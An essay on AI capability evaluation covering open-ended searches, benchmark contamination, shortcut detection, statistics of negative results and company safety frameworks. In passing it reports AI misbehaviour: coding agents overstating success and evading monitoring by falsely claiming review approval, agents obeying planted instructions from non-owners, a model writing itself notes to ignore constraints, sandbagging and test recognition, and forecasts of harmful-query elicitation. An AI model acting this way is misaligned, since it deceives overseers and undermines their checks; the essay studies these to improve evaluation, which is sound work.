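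A bigger weakness is that the table contains only conditions somebody thought to include. Piper's discovery that Claude could name her depended on who had written the text, a factor an evaluator might never have listed. The table also specifies the types of task, so it is better at revealing unexpected conditions for a skill than at suggesting new kinds of skill. With 375 pairs to examine, some will look impressive by chance.

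In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues used a related approach to study how models misbehave. They varied 12 features of an AI model's environment and used a statistical model to estimate how each affected the AI's tendency to take unauthorised actions. They also took steps to avoid circular analysis, in which researchers choose a hypothesis because it fits some data and then count the same data as evidence for it.

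### Comparing a new model with an old one

Evaluators often know an older model well, so they can look for what has changed in the new one. Researchers compare the internals of the two models with a tool called a crosscoder. They run both models on the same text, record their activations, and train the crosscoder to describe both sets of activations with one list of features. Some features are active in both models and others mainly in one. The researchers then read the passages that activate a feature active mainly in the new model, guess what the feature does, and test the guess.

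This method doesn't need a task or a scoring rule at first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends it to models with different designs and recommends it for finding "unknown unknowns" in new models. The paper treats the features as starting points that other methods must check. For example, a feature that responds to computer code might help a model attack programs or only help it recognise a programming language.

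A new ability may also appear without a new feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning mainly adjusts circuits a model already has. If so, a fine-tuned model could gain an important skill by using old features more strongly or in a new combination, and a search for new features might miss that skill. The search will also miss any feature that the chosen text doesn't activate. For the leading closed models, usually only the developer can run such a comparison.

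Comparing records of what two models did requires much less access. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a test of command-line tasks. Transluce used Docent, its software for analysing such records, to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks.

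In under an hour, the evaluators found a likely explanation for the newer model's lower score. It ran out of time on 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older model, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored seven points higher. That comparison leaves out many of the longest tasks, so it does not show that the newer model was better overall, but the original score apparently understated its ability.

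### Watching users and inviting experts

Studying what happens when people use a model is the closest equivalent to fieldwork. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it, without giving them a list of problems to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

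In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on something in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. A tester might have missed this problem, because it became clear only when the user ran the code and complained.

This signal is poorly suited to finding abilities, because someone who discovers a remarkable one will probably be pleased, and someone who gets useful help with a crime has no reason to complain. Researchers could instead search for surprise or delight, or for tasks that earlier models usually failed. Like Sheahan's study, such a search would still miss people whose settings don't let OpenAI use their conversations.

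Usage records can also show how common a known problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously overstated its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its work.

But such records exist only after people have started using the model. Developers can partly avoid this by simulating deployment. Anthropic describes the failures it found in simulations of AI agents at work as early warning signs, not real incidents. The simulations must still be realistic enough to include situations that users will create.

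Outside experts can explore a system without a fixed list of tests. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 colleagues of the researchers spent two weeks with AI agents that had email, file storage and a command line. Some made ordinary requests, and others impersonated the agents' owners or planted malicious instructions. In some of the 11 resulting case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners.

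This approach suits unknown problems because one clear example is enough to show that something can happen. An example is much weaker evidence of how often it happens, and failing to find an ability in two weeks would not mean the model lacked it. As with naming authors, the results also depend on who runs the tests.

### Does a model share its makers' blind spots?

Imagination still limits test design when a model replaces the human designers. The scientist model was trained on human writing, so it may generate the kinds of test that people already write about. It also selects which proposals count as interesting, and a judge with similar training may grade the answers.

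Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of model used to invent tasks affects what a search finds. Repeated runs with GPT-4o produced consistent collections of tasks, so another run would probably not have revealed much that it had overlooked. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented tasks for the same subject, it produced 2,873 new kinds, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had. They covered most of the same ground but also included unusual ideas, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echoes.

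So GPT-4o had blind spots that another company's model did not entirely share. Lu and colleagues suggest using several models together as scientists. This should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and an experiment with two of them can't reveal what both missed. Many of Claude's stranger tasks were also hard to score, since it is difficult to tell whether, for example, a language for an imaginary species is correct.

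Some tests also need material that a scientist model cannot invent, such as a real unpublished draft by a known journalist. The experiments by Lu and colleagues used only text, with one prompt and one answer at a time, so they could not have found the ability to tell where a photograph was taken. Giving the scientist model a varied collection of private documents and photographs might help more than running another 5,000 rounds.

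Researchers can measure how well an open-ended search works by planting a secret in a model and checking whether the search finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an AI investigator on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The investigator could talk to the model, analyse data and use tools for examining the model's internals. Under realistic conditions it found the goal only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

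Even the combined system missed the goal more than half the time, although the researchers knew there was something to find. The same method could measure how well a search finds unnamed abilities. For example, researchers could train a model to read text diagonally and see whether a scientist model ever tests for that ability.

### Has any of these methods beaten the users?

None of these studies reports that an open-ended search found an important ability before users did. Most of the studies examined models that were already public. Lu and colleagues began with GPT-4o, which people had been using since 2024, and all the models in *WeirdChat* were open.

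The searches did find behaviours their authors had not known about, but it is hard to establish who noticed them first. An independent test on LessWrong, *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, needed only 6 to 14 trials per condition to find that Qwen3 claimed to have used search tools it did not have. This resembles the later Qwen model's false claims about running code. In the ChatGPT study, the AI judges correctly identified differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but Sheahan checked their findings partly against complaints users had already posted on social media.

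Developers sometimes find surprises first. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had found during training or evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its usual constraints. These were behaviours rather than abilities, and the report does not credit any of the search methods described here with finding them. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking skill before release, but it was already looking for that skill.

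Outside researchers usually don't get a model before its users do, so they have had few chances to find its unknown abilities first. Companies could be searching for these abilities before release without publishing the results.

A fairer test would check whether a search can rediscover an ability that users have already found. The scientist model's training data must not include the discovery, which rules out most current models for an old case such as GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic. GPT-4o could be the scientist for Piper's discovery, because its training data ends in October 2023, before that discovery. Researchers could give it a mixed collection of unpublished human writing and ask it to invent tests for Claude Opus 4.7, without mentioning authorship. If none of the tests involved identifying a text's author, that would be a clear example of a blind spot, though a newer scientist model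 might do better.

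## When does an apparent ability turn out to be something else?

Anyone who tests a model on thousands of tasks will find some apparent abilities that the model lacks, and others that have a less surprising explanation. In a famous case on April 16, 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed a Google AI program answering questions in Bengali, and its correspondent claimed that Google had not trained the program in the language. James Manyika, a Google vice president, told *60 Minutes* that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali", as Quartz reported.

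The program was PaLM, which Google had trained on Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That was roughly 194 million tokens, according to The Daily Beast.

Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise, and that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. This is a much weaker claim, since PaLM had not learned a language it had never seen, though it may have learned to translate without being trained to. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it.

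Even a carefully described test can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the general ability a test is meant to measure, and they say a test has construct validity if it measures that ability accurately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who tests a model's mathematical ability by asking it to multiply three-digit numbers. Mathematical ability is the construct, and multiplication is only one task that draws on it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because their scores poorly predict how models perform in the real world.

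### Answers the model has seen before

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. With correct rewards, it rose by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training seemed to have brought out a skill the model already had.

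Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test, so they gave it only the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after its release, Qwen2.5 completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

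Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers from memory.

The evidence that Qwen had memorised many of the problems is strong, but memory may not explain the whole gain. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. The training may have amplified Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, or strong models in general may gain from such training, since some models from other families also improved. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports considerable gains on uncontaminated problems after training without correct answers. But that training rewarded format and length, so it does not show that random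 rewards would have worked.

Contamination also led OpenAI to abandon a major coding benchmark in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source programs, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them could be solved only by adding a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

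The same benchmark also underestimated models' abilities. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected fixes that worked.

### Shortcuts in the test items

A model can also succeed on items it has never seen by using a pattern that the test's designers did not intend. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 of these puzzles, presented as text with a digit for each colour, and also asked the models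 to state the rule.

With access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, while people who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73%. But for about 27% of o3's correct grids, the rule it stated was wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. According to Melanie Mitchell, who took part in the study, the intended rules were behind about 70% of the models' correct grids and 90% of people's.

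The comparison with people is less certain than those numbers suggest, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Only about 74% of the rules clearly matched the intended one. If most of the unclassified rules were unintended, the gap between people and o3 would nearly disappear.

The individual rules are better evidence that models used shortcuts. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. The colours were coded as arbitrary digits, so the size of the digits should not have mattered. But Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. For a row coded 2, 4, 7, this rule and the intended one both give 4. For 4, 2, 7, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's still gives 4.

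Beger and colleagues then replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and ? in ARC-AGI-1, the harder benchmark that inspired ConceptARC. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%, averaged over two runs. Beger and colleagues suggest this is because models have become too closely fitted to the usual digits. Alternatively, the symbols might be harder to read for some unrelated reason, which an evaluator could check by asking the model to copy a grid of symbols. Either way, GPT-5.2 solved most of the puzzles, so it was not relying on the digits alone.

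### Altered alphabets

Similar doubts led to the dispute, described earlier, over whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy. In a typical problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), first tested whether GPT-3 could still solve such problems with an unfamiliar alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. They shuffled up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and included the new order in the prompt. On the simplest problems, the models did much worse when the alphabet was unfamiliar, but people did not. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the hardest problems, people and models all did poorly.

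*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) tested whether the models' only trouble was counting along the new alphabet by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to look up each letter's position, and then did about as well as people. On one type of problem it usually skipped this step and got nine out of ten wrong. This is good evidence that counting was a large part of the difficulty.

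Counting does not explain everything. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. They also tested a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing. When the missing number was in its usual place, the bottom-right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of the puzzles and people solved 72%. When it was in a random position, GPT-4 solved 48% and people solved 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had not simply misread the grid. But the prompt told it to give only the answer, and it might have done better if it had been allowed to reason first.

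*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found similar unevenness in GPT-4's ability to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. As mentioned earlier, the study traced some of GPT-4's errors to its training in predicting text.

The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." An evaluator who tested only ordinary sentences with the common shift would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-4 decoded ciphers by default.

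But it would also have been wrong to conclude that GPT-4 couldn't do the task. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) showed that when GPT-4 worked step by step with numbers instead of letters, it could do the reasoning needed to decode these ciphers almost perfectly. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, improved a great deal on rare tasks but still decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and only 47% of the least likely. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

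### Help, generous scoring and selective reporting

An evaluator can unintentionally put a clue to the answer in the prompt, much as Clever Hans's questioners gave away answers without meaning to. Lewis and Mitchell found that the order of the choices was such a clue in the original analogy study's data. In one task, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. It was right in 16 of 18 cases when the correct story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. The original researchers used both orders, so the average was 75%. If they had always put the correct story first, they would have reported 89%.

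OpenAI faced a similar risk when it checked whether models remembered SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question the other models, with the correct fixes in GPT-5's instructions. If GPT-5 had included part of a fix in a question, the model being tested could have repeated it and seemed to remember it. OpenAI therefore had another model check whether GPT-5 had given away any of the fix in the strongest cases.

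The scoring rule can make the same answers look like mastery or failure. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Flawed puzzles probably don't explain most of the failures, because the models between them solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles.

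Neither score is enough on its own. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of individual grids right. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of the puzzles. It actually solved all ten for 23%, which suggests that it had found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial rule, or none, for others.

Training with random rewards raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500, but Llama and another open model, OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Qwen's own gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. If researchers had reported only Qwen's results on MATH-500, readers would have thought the method worked in general. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's starting score was much lower with the official chat format, so part of its apparent progress came from getting used to that format.

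Finally, a model's own report of success is weak evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the word searches and some of the coding agents that Zhang studied reported more success than they had achieved.

### When does the method matter?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can have a real ability even if it uses an unfamiliar method. Beger and colleagues do not count an unintended rule as incorrect if it fits the examples, and they point out that nonhuman methods can be an advantage, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. For most practical purposes, the method only needs to work reliably on the cases that matter.

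Contamination may be a good reason to throw out a benchmark score, but it doesn't justify ignoring a dangerous result in a safety evaluation, because an attack that a model memorised can do as much damage as one it invented.

A model's method matters when an evaluator has to predict what it will do in a new situation. A model that remembers how volunteers fixed a bug in a public program may be no help with a company's private code. Two models might get the same score on a test that uses only known flaws, even if one has memorised attacks that work only on computers without the fixes and the other can find new flaws and so threatens fully updated systems too.

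Researchers can look for a general method inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's activations on different puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activations even when the rest of the puzzle was different. A puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was still 72% among puzzles that looked alike. This suggests the model represents the operations in a general way. But the researchers did not alter the activations, so they don't know whether the model relies on these representations to solve puzzles.

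### How many findings are real?

Even a good test produces mostly false findings if few of the candidates are real. Suppose a search turns up 1,000 possible abilities and the model has 20 of them. The test detects a real ability 80% of the time and wrongly reports an absent one 5% of the time. It will find 16 of the 20 real abilities but also report 49 of the 980 that the model lacks. Only 16 of the 65 findings, about a quarter, are real.

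Now suppose the evaluators repeat the test on fresh items, with the same error rates, and keep only the abilities that pass again:

| | Candidates | Pass the first test | Pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real abilities | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| False ones | 980 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Share that are real | 2% | 25% | 84% |

Replicating each finding once raises the share that are real from a quarter to more than four-fifths. It also discards about three more real abilities, so the search now misses seven of the 20. An evaluator worried about a dangerous ability should therefore investigate a failed replication before dropping the finding.

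The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If 20 of the 49 false findings instead come from a shortcut that also works on the new items, those 20 will all pass again, along with one or two others, and only 37% of the remaining findings will be real. The new items therefore have to remove the suspected shortcut. New ConceptARC puzzles that still use digits for colours, for example, would leave any shortcut based on the digits in place.

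The share of candidates that are real before testing matters just as much. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the first test alone would give 160 true findings and 40 false ones, so 80% of the findings would be real. An ability that evaluators had good reason to expect therefore needs less confirmation than a strange one found in a huge automated search.

### Controls for a claimed discovery

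Before accepting that a model has an unexpected ability, evaluators should make these checks:

1. **State exactly what the training left out.** Google had not trained PaLM to translate Bengali, but it had trained it on Bengali text.
2. **Test for memory.** Give the model part of each item and see whether it can supply the rest, as Qwen did with MATH-500. Then test it on material that did not exist when its developer trained it.
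3. **Change details that should not matter.** Replacing digits with symbols lowered GPT-5.2's score, and moving the gap in a number puzzle lowered GPT-4's.
4. **Check that the new version is not harder for another reason.** The altered alphabets also required counting, and GPT-4 did much better when it could count with code.
5. **Use cases where rival explanations predict different answers.** A row coded 4, 2, 7 separates the middle colour from Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit.
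6. **Keep clues out of the prompt.** Vary the order of the answers, which affected GPT-4's choice of story, and check for leaks if the questioner knows the answer, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's audit.
7. **Choose the scoring rule in advance and report consistency.** Qwen3.5-27B's results on the new puzzles could be summarised as 93% or 23%.
8. **Report every model, test and starting score.** Random rewards looked far less impressive once researchers included Llama, OLMo2 and newer problems.
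9. **Confirm success without relying on the model's word.** Claude claimed to find words in grids where it had almost always failed.
10. **Repeat the test on fresh items, preferably with a different team.** In the example above, this raised the share of real findings from 25% to 84%, but a shortcut common to both tests held it to 37%.

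## How much does a failed search for an ability prove?

Before a release, developers often have to decide what to conclude from tests that found nothing. The model may lack the ability, or the tests may have been too small or used the wrong prompts. The tests may also be out of date within months.

### What 300 failures allow

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a model with success rate *p* fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*.

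| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred failed attempts do not rule out that a model would succeed 10,000 times if its users made a million attempts, though the true rate may be much lower, or zero. To rule out more than one success in those million attempts, the evaluators would have to make three million attempts themselves and see every one fail.

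Even this bound is often too low. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 prompts, and every prompt either always works or never does. The repeats then add no information, and up to 10% of such prompts could work. If the scorer detects only half of the real successes, the bound from 300 independent attempts doubles from 1% to 2%.

The bound also covers only the mix of prompts, tools and settings that the evaluator sampled. In 2020, someone who asked GPT-3 directly to solve 300 difficult multiplication problems, and got 300 wrong answers, could have been confident that asking directly worked less than 1% of the time. But even with a million more direct questions, they would have learned nothing about the fictional dialogues that got the same model to work step by step.

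The rule of three does not apply to a search for an ability that nobody has named, because such a search is not a series of identical attempts. The evaluator instead needs to know how often the search would find such an ability if the model had it. In the planted-goal experiment described earlier, the success rate was 13% for a single AI investigator and 42% for many working together. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden property. A failed search would lower that to 47% if a single investigator ran it and to 37% if many worked together. A method that worked 95% of the time would lower it to 5%. Nobody has measured these rates for unnamed abilities in a leading model, so for now the result of such a search is hard to convert into a probability.

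### Forecasting what a small test missed

As in Transluce's search for rare behaviours, two prompts that always fail in a small test may have very different chances of working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict behaviours that a small test would not show. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a particular behaviour. When the behaviour was giving one specific harmful answer, they could calculate even a tiny chance from the model's token probabilities.

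Most of the risk usually comes from the few most effective queries, and a larger set tends to include some that are even more effective. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that on a graph of −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) against log *n*, the points for the most effective queries lie close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. They had expected a line on theoretical grounds, because the highest values in large samples follow similar patterns under fairly general conditions.

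Here is an invented example in which an evaluator has tested 1,000 queries:

| Number of queries | Chance that the most effective one works on each attempt | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, so the next exponents are about −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2, for 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries. An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers, but a million similar queries would probably include one that produced a harmful answer within a few dozen attempts.

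Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how effective the best of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early.

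The researchers also forecast what share of queries would work more often than a chosen threshold, when such queries were so rare that the small test would probably not include one. These forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. In a more realistic experiment, they repeatedly sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and accepted any that contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

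Such a forecast is far more informative than a count of zero, but it has some of the same limits. It assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the evaluator, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The study's forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while leading models handle billions of queries a day. As with forecasts of new skills, someone also has to name the behaviour before it can be forecast.

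### How a model gains ability after its tests

A model can become more capable in practice after thorough testing, even if its developer never changes its weights. Users find better prompts, connect new tools, write better agent software, fine-tune the model, or let it compute for longer on each task.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains from published results. They sorted the improvements into tool use, prompting methods, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. They compared these by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning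 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

Newer results, such as the AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets, also show large gains, though in different units. The elicitation gap has no single up-to-date figure and may never have one, because its size depends on the task and on how good the original test was.

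Part of the gap can come from shortcuts in the developer's own tests. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of its safety policy in the first year, including evaluations that left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate its models' abilities. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Evaluators can do better work with the extra time, but users also have longer to get more out of a model than the last evaluation did.

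### When a model may be holding back

All these calculations assume that the model does its best. A model may instead recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it can, which evaluators call sandbagging. In either case, three million failures are no better evidence about its ability than 300.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

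Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators can respond to sandbagging either by using an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. To set that bound, they need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as the abilities of similar models.

Evaluators can also take suspicion of sandbagging too far and use it to dismiss any negative result, like animal researchers who blame the task for every failure. Fine-tuning helps to some extent, since it often recovered skills that researchers had hidden in password-locked models. Failure after good fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill than failure with prompts alone.

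### What companies and the European Union ask for

Companies often use negative results to decide that a model does not need stronger safeguards. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds.

The table compares four sets of rules. The Anthropic column is based on version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's rules come from its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The Google DeepMind column describes its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

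| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elicitation effort** | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no fixed minimum | Enough to approximate what likely attackers could get, including fine-tuning if it will release the weights | Agent software and other additions that users are likely to make | State of the art, and a match for realistic attackers |
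| **Safety margin** | No number, but an account of the risk that remains after safeguards | "Appropriate" margins, with no number | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next tests | Must allow for weak elicitation and later gains, with no number |
| **Outside access** | Required for a heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research, or at the request of a trust that oversees the company | "When available and feasible", if a model needs deeper testing | Optional | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
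| **Retesting** | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis for much more capable models | When elicitation methods or the conditions of release change, with a decision every six months on updating reports for the most capable models | Regular, and more often if progress is fast | Updated reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

None of the four sets a numerical margin, though Anthropic used to have one. Its 2023 policy included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between a model and the danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to match the expected efforts of attackers and to estimate informally how much further progress would add. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also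 said that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that a sixfold buffer could have been too small. A single improvement worth a fivefold increase in training compute would have used up most of the buffer, and one worth a twentyfold increase would have far exceeded it, unless the evaluators' tests already included that improvement. Dropping a number that nobody could justify was therefore reasonable. But it is much easier for outsiders to check whether a company kept a sixfold buffer than whether it made a "significant effort".

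The requirement to match attackers' efforts is also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had justified their elicitation methods against this requirement. One company, which scored 50%, listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools in its framework but gave no evidence that these were enough and did not connect them to what attackers might do.

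OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it also uses some tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. These positions are compatible if the test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through it. OpenAI notes that passing such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous. Failing it rules out the capability only if the elicitation was good, because a better prompt might have let the model pass.

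As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, so companies lose their simplest evidence of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

One response is to reverse the burden of proof. Even without direct evidence, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. It first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking skill, which calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that the company ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for firm evidence would have delayed the company's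 preparations.

Nearly all of these margins and thresholds concern abilities that somebody has named. The EU code partly addresses this by also calling for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but no test is guaranteed to find them.

### Stating the assumptions

Developers can respond to these weaknesses by writing down what their conclusion depends on. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A safety case for a model that failed a test of some dangerous ability might rest on four assumptions:

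- The test was no harder than the real task.
- Attackers will not put in more effort than the evaluators did.
- Elicitation methods will not improve by more than the safety margin before the next test.
- The model was not holding back.

If the four assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all of them are true. If one is false, the test is no longer good evidence that the model lacks the ability, though the model may still lack it. Listing the assumptions lets critics challenge a particular one and shows the developer what to monitor. For example, if someone publishes a much better elicitation method, the third assumption may fail and the developer should test again.

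In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

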